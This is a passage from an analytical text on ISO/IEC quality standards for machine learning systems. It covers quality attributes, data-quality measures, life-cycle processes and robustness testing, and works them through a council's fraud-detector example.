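Siebert and colleagues call it "still an open issue" whether ISO/IEC 25010 is the right framework for ML components. A model's fit to its data could be classified under functional correctness, but they found scope compliance harder to categorize.

### Sorting 163 attributes

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, made a related complaint about ISO/IEC 25059 in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (February 2026). They object that the standard mixes attributes of a system with attributes of an ML component, which they define as a trained model together with the data pipeline that feeds it. Often a separate team or an outside firm builds the component and can't test attributes that only appear in the assembled system.

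Lewis and colleagues give the example of co-existence, the ability of a product to share a machine with other products without harming them. The supplier of the fraud detector can't test this, because it doesn't have the council's payroll system. But the council can set limits that the supplier can test. If payroll takes 48 of the server's 64 gigabytes of memory on the night before payday, the detector must use no more than 16 and finish by morning. The system's need for co-existence is now expressed as limits on the component's resource utilization and time behaviour. Lewis and colleagues call these limits system-derived requirements. The idea seems more useful than the list of attributes they later produced.

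ISO/IEC partly answers the complaint in its January 2026 draft of 25023, where it notes that a component can sometimes count as a product by itself. The supplier could evaluate the detector alone and leave out whatever doesn't apply, but it would have to work out for itself what to leave out.

Lewis and colleagues collected 163 attributes from ISO/IEC 25010, 25019 and 25059 and from two published studies, one of them from Booking.com. They put each attribute and its definition on a card, then sorted similar cards into 80 groups. Two software engineers and two data scientists then assigned each group one or more types.

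| Type | Groups |
|---|---|
| Component: an evaluator can test it on the component | 44 |
| System with demands on the component: it applies to the system but places requirements on the component | 65 |
| System only: an evaluator can test it only on the whole system | 10 |

Forty groups, including fairness and time behaviour, have both the component mark and the mark for system demands. Four have only the component mark, 25 have only the system-demands mark, and ten are system only. These add up to 79, one short of 80. Lewis and colleagues give the 65 groups with the system-demands mark as 82% of the total, which fits 66 better, so the 65 is probably an error.

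Half the groups exist at both levels, so the same word can refer to two different quantities, as "recall" did for the detector and the council. This overlap matters more than the slip because if a contract uses the word "fairness" without specifying the level, the parties are likely to argue about what it means.

The four raters were specialists with the definitions in front of them, but before they discussed their marks, they often disagreed about which object an attribute belonged to. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.539, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Light's kappa, a similar statistic, was 0.541. The raters hadn't expected high agreement because their backgrounds were so different, and they settled their differences by discussion. Still, such moderate agreement is discouraging for a method that is supposed to lead two evaluators to the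 same answer.

The team merged the 44 component groups into 35 attributes, dropped trustworthiness as a composite of several others, and after more rounds of discussion had 30 attributes in seven categories:

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
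| Consistency | repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behaviour |
| Maintenance and evolution | domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
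| Security and privacy | privacy, resistance |

The team presents all 30 attributes as testable on a component, which is doubtful for some of the responsible AI attributes. For example, if a component wrongly flags a family for fraud, the harm depends on whether the council stops the family's payments while it investigates, and the supplier can't find that out by testing on its own machines. The team unanimously removed scalability because it is mainly a property of the system. Societal and ethical risk should probably have been removed for the same reason.

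### What 22 practitioners said

In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed practitioners at a government technology transition centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company, and received 22 complete responses. An open question about which properties to test drew 128 answers. About 19% of them concerned accuracy and related measures, while inference quality, latency and bias each accounted for about 6%.

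The researchers overstate this result when they describe it as the "overwhelming dominance" of predictive quality. Accuracy had by far the largest share of answers, but four in five named something else. The question also asked what "do you (or should you) usually test", so an answer could describe what respondents test or only what they think they should test. The survey is therefore weak evidence that teams test little besides accuracy, though that may well be true.

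The respondents also rated each of the 30 attributes. They considered resistance to malicious use the hardest to test, followed by resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. The five easiest were resource utilization, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility and time behaviour. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important.

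Responsible AI received the most mixed ratings, and more respondents rated its attributes unimportant to test than did so for any other category. Lewis and colleagues suggest that respondents may not think the testing is worth the effort, or may assume that someone handles these matters during data collection. Respondents may also not have seen how to test a component for risk to society.

All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes uncovers more problems before a component goes into production, though few people would probably dispute that. The respondents came by invitation, and just over half had at most a reading knowledge of quality attributes, so some of their difficulty ratings must be guesses. The study did not compare the faults found by teams with and without the quality model. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and plan a larger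 evaluation. With so few respondents, the contrast between the easiest and hardest attributes is more believable than the exact order.

The team has already built the list into MLTE, an open-source tool for testing ML components. The tool's catalogue has at least one example test for every attribute.

### Formulas for the new sub-characteristics

An example test is not yet a standard measure, and standard measures are scarce for the sub-characteristics that ISO/IEC added in 2023, both for AI and in its general models. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes measures for both sets and attributes the shortage to standards that are no longer aligned with each other. ISO/IEC TS 25058 explains how to evaluate the AI additions but gives no formulas for them, and it relies on catalogues of measures from 2016.

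Some of the proposals are simple enough to use now. For intervenability, the paper adopts two measures from Guo and colleagues: the share of interventions that succeed and the average time they take. The council could have its operators try to switch off the fraud detector 50 times, including some attempts during the busiest hour of the month, and record both measures. This would test the whole system, since a switch that works on the supplier's laptop may not work on the council's network.

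For functional adaptability, the paper borrows two measures from research on models that keep learning. Backward transfer measures how learning a new task changes a model's results on earlier tasks, and forward transfer measures how it affects later ones. If the supplier trains the detector on council-tax discounts and its accuracy on housing claims drops from 97% to 94%, backward transfer is minus three percentage points. This partly solves the problem of the property's lack of a scale, because an evaluator can at least record forgetting as a loss. Neither measure helps with a system that adapts by switching between finished models.

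The paper also describes a fix to the payroll formula by Oviedo and colleagues. An evaluator runs the test cases for each requirement repeatedly and counts the requirement as met only if the share of successes exceeds a set threshold. This threshold defines whether the fraud detector's one function is correct, so B can include it. However, the result is still subject to sampling error. If the threshold is 75% recall, a detector that passes on one sample of 100 frauds could fail on another.

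Other proposals are less ready for use. Transparency gets separate technical, interaction and social scores, and two evaluators might not agree on them. Self-descriptiveness is how clearly a system shows what it is doing and what the user can do next. Earlier researchers measured it as the ratio of comment lines to executable statements in the code. The 2026 paper argues that this ratio ignores the user's interaction with the system, and proposes measures based on a standard for interface design.

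Nobody has yet validated the set as a whole. The researchers plan to try it on real systems and expect trouble getting enough information about them. They keep the older measures for the unchanged sub-characteristics but leave open whether those measures work for AI. Some of their own measures may soon be redundant, since the January 2026 draft of 25023 has measures for safety, which the 2016 edition lacked.

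### Fitting existing benchmarks into SQuaRE

Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, is more optimistic. Trenta, a member of the Italian technical committee on AI standards, checked whether three existing examples of AI evaluation fit the SQuaRE method. The first was Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which by Trenta's count applied 57 measures of 13 characteristics to 36 models in 42 scenarios. The second was Papers with Code, a repository of research papers with benchmark results for 5,189 tasks, and the third was an International Telecommunication Union recommendation on testing AI processors. Trenta concluded that all three could count as compliant with the ISO standards for AI quality. Even HELM's measure of toxic text qualified, because SQuaRE lets evaluators add their own characteristics.

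This shows that the SQuaRE format is flexible enough for AI, but also that compliance requires little. Trenta concedes that Papers with Code compares models on a single data set in a simplified environment and doesn't rate them across several characteristics. If such a comparison counts as compliant, a buyer learns very little from a claim of compliance.

Trenta's distinction between local and global benchmarking is more helpful. Local benchmarking means measuring a product against its own targets, which an organisation can always do. Global benchmarking means comparing different products, which is much harder because their models, training data and operating conditions differ even when they do the same job. The council can test any fraud detector against the claims made for it, but it can't rank two suppliers by the results in their brochures, since one may have tested on data with 1% fraud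 and the other on data with 10%.

For an overall score, Trenta suggests

Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

where M is a measurement, B is the best value on record for that measure, and W is the weight of the characteristic. An evaluator has to apply it with care. A response time of two seconds against a best of one gives a ratio of 2, so the slower product scores higher unless somebody turns the fraction upside down.

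### Which attributes have usable measures

A measure is usable only if two evaluators can repeat the calculation and the measure applies to the object the buyer cares about. The attributes differ a great deal in how well their measures meet these conditions.

| Attribute | Best available measure | Object to test | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time behaviour, resource utilization | Seconds, memory, energy | Component, then system | Yes |
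| Functional correctness of a classifier | Recall and precision, with an interval and the share of positive cases | Component, then system | Yes |
| User controllability, intervenability | Success rate and time taken | System, with its real operators | Probably, though the measures need trials |
| Functional adaptability | Backward and forward transfer | Successive versions of a model | Only for models that keep learning |
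| Fairness | Equalized odds and its rivals | Component, then system | Partly |
| Interpretability, transparency | Size of the model; scores for information given | Component for the first, system for the second | Only as rough proxies |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | None that evaluators agree on | System in use | No |

Most of the measures that work best are for attributes that ordinary software also has. The main exception is correctness, which developers of classifiers have measured for decades. TS 4213 mostly documents their methods.

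Fairness is only partly usable because, as Siebert and colleagues note, some of its measures are incompatible with one another, so the buyer has to choose a definition before anyone can test for it. Splitting the data by group also quickly leaves too few cases for a precise estimate. Suppose 20 of the council's 100 frauds came from one minority group and the detector caught 16 of them. Its recall for the group is 80%, the same as overall, but the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%. The council would need about 50,000 claims to measure the group's recall as precisely as the overall figure.

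## Standards for the data and the development process: ISO/IEC 5259 and 5338

The council is unlikely to find 50,000 investigated claims to test its fraud detector. It can still ask the supplier which past claims went into the training data, who decided which of them were fraudulent, and what the supplier will do if the detector gets worse. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning, and ISO/IEC 5338 covers the processes for building and maintaining an AI system.

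Conventional software also has standards for data and processes, but a buyer of payroll software depends on them less because a tester can check the product against written rules. ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC, 2023), warns that formal testing of a model's correctness has "inherent limitations and uncertainties".

The fraud detector learns from the investigators' labels, and the tester scores it against the same labels. It may therefore score well by repeating the investigators' mistakes, so somebody has to check the data.

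### The six parts of ISO/IEC 5259

The full title of the series is *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*. It has six parts:

| Part | Subject | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | Vocabulary |
| 2 | A data quality model, measures, and guidance on reporting | Formulas for checking a supplier's figures |
| 3 | Requirements and guidance for managing data quality | Requirements to check an organisation against |
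| 4 | A process framework, including how to organise labelling | Guidance |
| 5 | Governance: how an organisation's leaders oversee data quality | Guidance |
| 6 | Ways of visualising data quality | Background only |

Part 4 has separate guidance for different kinds of machine learning. Its guidance for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, focuses on the labelling (ISO/IEC, 2024). ISO/IEC (2026) published Part 6 in May as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

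An auditor would mainly use part 3. It specifies requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality, but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (ISO/IEC, 2024). The formulas for measuring data quality are in part 2, which extends ISO/IEC 25024, an older catalogue of data measures. Like ISO/IEC 25023, part 2 sets no passing values (ISO/IEC, 2024). The supplier of the fraud detector could therefore set a low target for correct labels, meet it, document everything and pass an audit against part 3.

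ISO/IEC 5259 gives teams a vocabulary and a set of formulas for data quality, but they have to decide which results are acceptable. This is awkward for teams that have to prove their data are good. "They ask you to show that your training data meets quality and compliance requirements," says one practitioner in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of how teams deal with European rules on data. CEN adopted part 2 without changes as EN ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2025), and European committees have separate projects on datasets and bias for the AI Act.

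### What part 2 adds to ISO/IEC 25012

ISO/IEC 25012, the SQuaRE model for data, has 15 characteristics. Some describe the data themselves, some the system that stores the data, and some both. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 (ISO/IEC, 2024) keeps all of them except confidentiality and adds nine for analytics and machine learning.

| Group | Characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
|---|---|
| The data | accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
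| The data and the system | accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| The system | availability, portability, recoverability |
| Added for machine learning | auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

The payroll office needs the right bank details for each employee, but those details don't need to be balanced or diverse. A model learns from the whole collection, so a supplier can have 10,000 correct records and still have a poor training set if they all come from private tenants. Balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity describe the collection, while relevance and effectiveness describe how well it suits a particular task.

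Several of the additions are close to existing characteristics. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has to explain how auditability differs from traceability, and relevance from effectiveness. Its distinction between currentness and timeliness is clearer. Data are current if they are recent enough, and timely if they arrive in time for use. For example, a claimant's correct change of address fails on timeliness if it reaches the council the day after the payment run.

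ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has its own list in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which gives a formula and an example for each of 18 metrics. One of them is label quality, which is not a separate characteristic in ISO/IEC 5259-2.

### Ten claims

Most of the measures have the form X = A/B, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain. B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and A is the number that fulfil it. Suppose the supplier sends the council a sample of ten claims from its training data:

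| Claim | Age | Monthly rent (£) | Landlord | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 780 | private | honest |
| 2 | 71 | 520 | council | honest |
| 3 | 29 | (empty) | private | fraud |
| 4 | 45 | 640 | council | honest |
| 5 | 52 | 910 | private | honest |
| 6 | 38 | 705 | private | fraud |
| 7 | 63 | 480 | council | (empty) |
| 8 | 27 | 830 | private | honest |
| 9 | 41 | 690 | private | honest |
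| 10 | 58 | 560 | council | honest |

An investigator then reopens the nine labelled claims and finds that claim 5 was fraudulent. The council can calculate the following scores:

| Measure | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value completeness | filled cells | all cells | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| Record completeness | rows with no empty cell | all rows | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Label completeness | rows with a label | all rows | 9/10 = 0.90 |
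| Syntactic accuracy of the labels | labels with a permitted value | all labels | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Semantic accuracy of the labels | labels that match the truth | all labels | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Balance | claims in the smaller class | claims in the larger class | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Representativeness | groups found in the data | groups in the target population | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The balance row uses the ratio of classes, which Siebert and colleagues list, because the six balance measures in Jung and colleagues' inventory of ISO/IEC 5259-2 are all for images. The representativeness row shows one plausible way to apply the general formula. The sample covers two of the council's four kinds of tenant (private, council, housing association and hostel).

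The value completeness score of 0.95 and the record completeness score of 0.80 reflect the same two gaps, so a supplier can quote whichever it prefers. The two accuracy scores for the labels take different amounts of work to measure. A computer can instantly confirm that every label is either "honest" or "fraud", but somebody had to investigate claim 5 again to find out that its label was wrong.

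Representativeness is the shakiest score because B is a list that somebody drew up. If the council forgets that people in hostels claim housing benefit, B falls to three and the score rises to 0.67. The ratio also ignores how many claims come from each group. ISO/IEC 5259-2 has another measure, which it classes under consistency, that compares a column's distribution with a reference distribution. Jung and colleagues' software calculates it as one minus a distance, and for a column of categories the distance can be

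d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is a category's share of the data and qᵢ its share of the reference. Suppose 40% of the council's claimants rent privately, 30% from the council and 20% from housing associations, while 10% live in hostels. The sample has 60% private and 40% council tenants, so d = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3 and the score is 0.7. This measure takes account of the shares, but it requires the council to know them.

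Balance and representativeness can also conflict. Only 1% of the council's real claims are fraudulent, so a training set with equal numbers of each class would be perfectly balanced but very unrepresentative. Japan AISI notes that the two can differ, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, treats class balance as one of four dimensions of representativeness, along with variety, dataset size and granularity. A supplier may have good reason to add fraudulent claims to the training data, because a model learns little from a few examples. The test data should still contain about 1% fraudulent claims, or the council will get a misleading precision figure.

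### Running the measures on a computer

Jung and colleagues report that organisations hardly use the ISO measures, because the standards leave open how to implement them. For example, the formula for syntactic accuracy requires a count of accurate values, but includes no method for recognising them. The researchers sorted the measures into three classes. Some, such as a count of empty cells, need only the data. Others need a parameter, such as a list of permitted values, which an expert can set or a program can learn from clean data. The rest need human judgement. About a quarter of the 50 or so measures the researchers list from ISO/IEC 5259-2 are in this last class, including the representativeness ratio.

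They then wrote software for 20 measures and tested it on data they had deliberately damaged. In a dataset of 1,000 hospital records, putting typing errors into half the values of the affected columns lowered syntactic accuracy by 0.49. Replacing values with others from the same column lowered it by only 0.004, because every wrong value was still a permitted one. An investigator who marks a fraud as honest makes this kind of error. Semantic accuracy did fall, by 0.57, but the researchers measured it by having a language model judge each value in context. Another measure, which counts unique values, improved as the data got worse, because each typing error created a new unique value.

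A second experiment measured the effect on a classifier that predicted which patients had fallen. It used 745,380 synthetic patient records, and just under 1% of the patients had fallen. The researchers damaged the data in five ways meant to imitate real accidents, such as a program that puts birth years in the wrong century.

| Share of cells with errors | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
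| Classifier's area under the ROC curve | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.776 |
| Share of values within the valid range | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Value completeness | 0.583 | 0.535 | 0.462 | 0.340 |
| Syntactic accuracy | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Record completeness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An area of 0.5 under the ROC curve is no better than guessing. As the errors increase, the classifier's area and most of the data scores decline steadily. Jung and colleagues conclude that their measures track the errors that lower the classifier's performance.

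That is true, but it helps a buyer less than it seems to. The researchers increased the errors themselves, so any measure that responds to those errors had to decline along with the classifier's performance. The scores also can't be converted into one another. The classifier did fairly well on data with 42% of the affected cells empty and no complete records, so a contract requiring a record completeness of 0.95 would have rejected usable data. The errors were only in the test records, and the classifier had been trained on undamaged ones. The experiment therefore measures how bad inputs affect a trained model, but a buyer who asks about training data wants to know how errors in that data affect what the model learns.

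The software also needs a clean reference dataset to learn what good data look like. Jung and colleagues argue that this is less work than writing rules by hand, which is probably right, but they acknowledge that the software will miss any kind of error present in the reference. If the council's old files contain many frauds marked as honest, the software will treat similar records as normal.

### Where data quality loses its meaning

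*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper by vehicle researchers, states that "the quality of datasets is not a measurable quantity". It applies the ISO/IEC 5259 approach, in which an evaluator measures individual characteristics in the context of an application. Claim 3 shows why the application matters. Its missing rent would be a serious defect in a study of local rents, but it could help detect fraud if people who invent a tenancy tend to leave the rent blank. In that case, filling in the average rent would raise the completeness score but remove information useful for detecting fraud.

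Japan AISI accepts this, makes fitness for purpose one of its principles, and advises against pursuing perfection. Its checks for representativeness still conflict. They call for the dataset to match the target population, but one of the examples of bad practice is "ignoring rare but critical conditions". A dataset that matches the population will contain very few examples of rare conditions. To have enough examples of children running into the road at night, the developer of a pedestrian detector has to collect more than a typical drive would supply.

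Representativeness also depends on knowing the target population, which ISO/IEC defines as the population "to which inferences are to be made". For the fraud detector, that population is next year's claims, which don't exist yet. The council can use last year's claims as a substitute, but only the investigated ones have trustworthy labels. If investigators have always been suspicious of private tenants, the labelled frauds will mostly involve private tenants, and even a dataset that matches the files perfectly will misrepresent the actual pattern of fraud.

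General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, make both problems much worse. Their users may ask about anything, so nobody can list the groups that B should count. Their developers take much of the training data from the web, in quantities no team could read. Simple counts are still feasible. Jung and colleagues' software scored 41 million taxi trips in under two minutes per measure. The check for semantic accuracy is much slower because it sends one request to a language model for each record. They estimate that it would take 1.25 million seconds, about two weeks, for the same taxi trips. At that speed, ten billion web pages would take nearly ten years. A developer with more machines could do it faster, but the results would still depend on what one language model classifies as true.

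The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) assesses those summaries. A good summary tells a buyer where the text came from but can't provide an error rate, so the buyer has to judge the data by the process the developer used to collect and filter it.

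### What ISO/IEC 5338 takes over, changes and adds

ISO/IEC 5338 builds on two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for whole systems, which may include hardware and people. It covers 33 processes. Thirty come from the older standards, some unchanged and some modified, and three are new:

- Knowledge acquisition is the work of finding what experts know and turning it into a form that a system can use.
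- AI data engineering covers acquiring data and preparing them for a model, including labelling.
- Continuous validation means testing a model after it has gone into use.

ISO/IEC adopts some processes unchanged, such as infrastructure management. It modifies others, such as acquisition, because a buyer of AI may also have to buy data. ISO/IEC warns that agreeing on a dataset in a contract, and deciding whether to accept it, is "very difficult to formalize". It nevertheless published a catalogue of data measures a year later.

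For seven of the modified processes, including supply, quality management and project planning, ISO/IEC 5338 defines no additional activities or tasks. It only lists points that organisations "should consider", such as allowing time for experiments and recording them so that nobody repeats them. ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a supplier can conform in those seven areas by doing what the older standards already required.

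Continuous validation is the most valuable addition because it directly addresses drift. The terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, reserved it for systems that keep learning, but ISO/IEC 5338 also applies it to frozen models. ISO/IEC distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in what the right output would be. It describes this decay as "uniquely measurable" for AI models.

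For the fraud detector, only data drift is easy to measure. The council can compare this month's rents and ages with last year's with almost no effort. To find out whether the detector is missing more frauds, the council has to investigate claims that the detector passed. In the original test, 20 of the 9,722 unflagged claims were fraudulent, so a random check of 500 would find about one on average. If the number of missed frauds doubled, the check would find about two on average, and the council couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

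### One update of the fraud detector

Suppose the council moves its claims online in April. In May the detector flags 450 of 10,000 claims instead of 278, and investigators find fraud in 81 of them, so precision has dropped from 29% to 18%. The council's staff notice this through continuous validation and call the supplier.

The supplier returns to system requirements definition and agrees new terms with the council: a recall of at least 75% on online claims, with no more than 300 flags per 10,000. It then talks to the investigators, a process ISO/IEC calls knowledge acquisition. ISO/IEC includes this process in the sequence for models built from human rules but not in the one for machine learning, although it says that a machine learning team also needs such knowledge to select and prepare its data. The investigators explain that the new form asks for weekly rent instead of monthly rent,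 and no longer asks how long the claimant has lived at the address. The detector had treated the low rents as suspicious. An automatic range check could easily have missed the change. Jung and colleagues' range check missed values they had divided by 100, because the results were still within the valid range.

In AI data engineering, the supplier converts the rents, removes the missing field and has investigators label 4,000 online claims. The measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2 are useful here because the supplier can report label completeness and have a second investigator check a sample of the labels. Retraining and tuning come under the implementation and maintenance processes. The supplier uses half the claims for training and keeps the other half for verification, the test before release. The new version passes and goes into service through the transition process, and continuous validation starts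 again.

The supplier has done something under every heading, but the council still knows rather little about the new detector. At a fraud rate of 1%, the 2,000 claims in the verification test contain only about 20 frauds, so a measured recall of 80% would be as imprecise as the earlier figure for the minority group. ISO/IEC defines conformance as implementing all the processes, activities and tasks in the standard, or justifying in writing why one isn't relevant. The supplier and the council have to decide whether 20 frauds are enough.

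### From a good process to a good detector

The best support for the argument from process to product is that measurements of the product can't be interpreted without knowing the process. A recall of 80% is meaningful only if none of the test claims were in the training data, the labels came from real investigations, and the supplier didn't try 50 versions on the same test and report only the best result. The council can check these conditions only from the supplier's records, because the recall figure could be the same whether or not they were met.

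Process evidence also applies to future versions. The council's March test was nearly useless once the new form arrived in April, but the supplier's habit of monitoring and retesting still had some value in May.

The weaker part of the argument is the inference from a supplier's conformity to the quality of its product. ISO/IEC 5338 has an annex that applies the traditional life cycle processes to a collection of AI use cases, which helps to show where those processes fit. To test whether they work, a study would have to compare how often products fail when suppliers follow the standard and when they don't, and there seems to be no such study. Even that comparison could mislead, because a well-run firm is likely to have both orderly processes and good engineers, and the engineers may account for the difference.

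An example with invented numbers shows how much the council might learn from a supplier's conformity. Suppose half the suppliers make a good detector, and that 80% of those follow ISO/IEC 5338, against 40% of the others. If a supplier follows the standard, the chance that its detector is good rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. With these numbers, the council learns more from nonconformity than from conformity. This seems realistic, because a supplier that can't say where its labels came from has given the council good reason to distrust its figures.

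The benefit shrinks as conformity becomes common. If every council demanded it, nearly every supplier would find a way to comply. If 95% of the good suppliers and 90% of the others conformed, the chance that a conforming supplier's detector is good would be 51%, barely higher than without the requirement. The same concern applies to management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The council would do better to ask for the records of the last update, including how many frauds were in the test and how many versions the supplier tried, because a poor supplier can't improve those figures without doing some of the work.

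## Robustness as a quality attribute

The records of the supplier's last update show how the fraud detector performed when claims moved online. The council would also like to know how the detector will perform after the next change. That depends on its robustness, which in ISO/IEC 25059 means keeping functional correctness "under any circumstances".

No finite test can establish that. There are 256 to the power 3n possible colour images with n pixels, as ISO/IEC (2023) notes in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proving the robustness of neural networks. Even for a ten-pixel image, that number has 73 digits. The number of valid English sentences is infinite.

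A tester who samples inputs at random can at least estimate how often the system fails. If 10,000 claims produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. But this estimate applies only to claims from the same source as the sample, while robustness under "any circumstances" covers claims from every source. A low failure rate also offers little protection against a fraudster, who searches for a claim that the system will wrongly accept.

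The evaluator therefore has to name the circumstances. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of test methods, gives robustness to inputs unlike a network's training data as an example of a badly defined goal (ISO/IEC, 2021). The same network can meet this goal completely or fail it completely, depending on which inputs the tester picks.

In the draft of a third part, ISO/IEC (2025) turns the advice into requirements. The evaluator must document the domain (the range of inputs the system is for) and the unusual conditions being tested. The evaluator must also set and justify a threshold before measuring. By June 2026 ISO/IEC had closed the vote on this part but still listed it as a draft.

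### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A poor microphone, a blurred scan | How far correctness drops as the noise grows |
| Natural distribution shift | Austrian speakers using a system built for Germany | The gap in correctness between the intended domain and the new one |
| Adversarial input | A claimant who alters details to avoid a flag | The share of inputs misclassified when the attacker may change each by a fixed maximum |
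| Rewording of a prompt | A typing error, a reordered question | How often the answer changes, or how often every version gets a correct answer |

A distribution shift can occur without any unfamiliar input. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recognition system designed for equal numbers of men and women whose users turn out to be 80% men. Suppose it gets 96% of words right for men and 90% for women. Its overall score rises from 93% to 94.8%, and would fall to 91.2% if 80% of the users were women. The system is the same in all three cases, so a buyer who sees only the overall score could mistake a change in users for a change in quality.

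To test robustness to adversarial input, the tester runs an attack such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the input in the direction that increases the model's error. The measured error rate is a minimum, because a better attack might find more errors. Stronger attacks have often broken defences that had seemed to work, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists several studies in which this happened.

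Testing how a model handles rewording takes less work because many of the tests don't require correct answers. A tester can swap two neighbouring letters in a message, or add a random web address at the end, and check whether the output changes. However, a model passes even if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

### Local robustness

Most of the mathematics concerns a narrower property. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

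f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance e of x.

The evaluator chooses both e and the meaning of "distance". In one of ISO/IEC's examples, the network correctly classifies a photograph as a car and must give the same answer when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that photograph. Global robustness covers all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify, except in systems whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as those that prevent aircraft collisions.

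Suppose a simple fraud detector flags every rent below £500. At a rent of £520, it is locally robust for e = £15 but not for e = £25. Moving the limit only moves the problem to other claims, since any detector that flags some rents and passes others must change its answer somewhere. Requiring local robustness at the same distance for every input is therefore unreasonable, but evaluators can report the share of test inputs at which the detector is locally robust for a given e.

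They also have to decide whether the answer should stay the same, since a £25 difference could be a typing error or evidence of fraud. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has a second property, sensitivity, for how much the output varies when inputs change. In its note on the term, however, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is the reverse of the definition.

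### The methods in ISO/IEC 24029

The series sorts test methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Some statistical methods compare a system's correctness on a reference data set with its correctness on data that contain a given change. If correctness drops by less than the threshold, the system is considered robust to that change. When testers can make the change artificially, they pair each altered input with its original and count the pairs that fail. Other statistical methods estimate the probability of a rare failure by concentrating the search where failures are more likely.

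The draft also requires tests of "meaningful combinations" of changes, such as rain at night. Ten kinds of change make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the evaluator has a lot of discretion over which combinations count as meaningful. The draft also suggests treating low entropy, which means confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. The council should be wary of this suggestion, because a detector can be confident and wrong.

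Formal methods try to prove a property for every input in a stated region. The evaluator describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One technique, abstract interpretation, follows a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If the output range lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, the property is proved.

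Results can be inconclusive because these ranges are approximate. For example, if two units in a network always hold the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges will calculate a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this problem but scale poorly to large networks. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and in 2023 ISO/IEC still listed scale as a difficulty.

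Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarking and testing after the fact. The council could run the detector in one district for three months and ask its investigators whether the detector behaves sensibly. They might notice a problem that was not on the list of changes. But a second group of investigators might judge the same behaviour differently, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that such results may not be reproducible. ISO/IEC also says that none of the three kinds of method assesses robustness as a whole, and that evaluators combine them in practice.

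Robustness also depends on whether the object under test is the model or the whole system. The draft of part 3 allows an organisation to achieve robustness by detecting unusual inputs and handing them to a person. If the detector had flagged the weekly rents as unlike anything in its training data and sent those claims to a clerk, the council's whole system would have been robust to the new form even though the model wasn't. The evaluator would then test how well the system detects unusual claims.

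### A guarantee for one image

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, provides a robustness guarantee even for large networks. It builds a smoothed classifier from an existing one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation s to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within the radius

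R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of z are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

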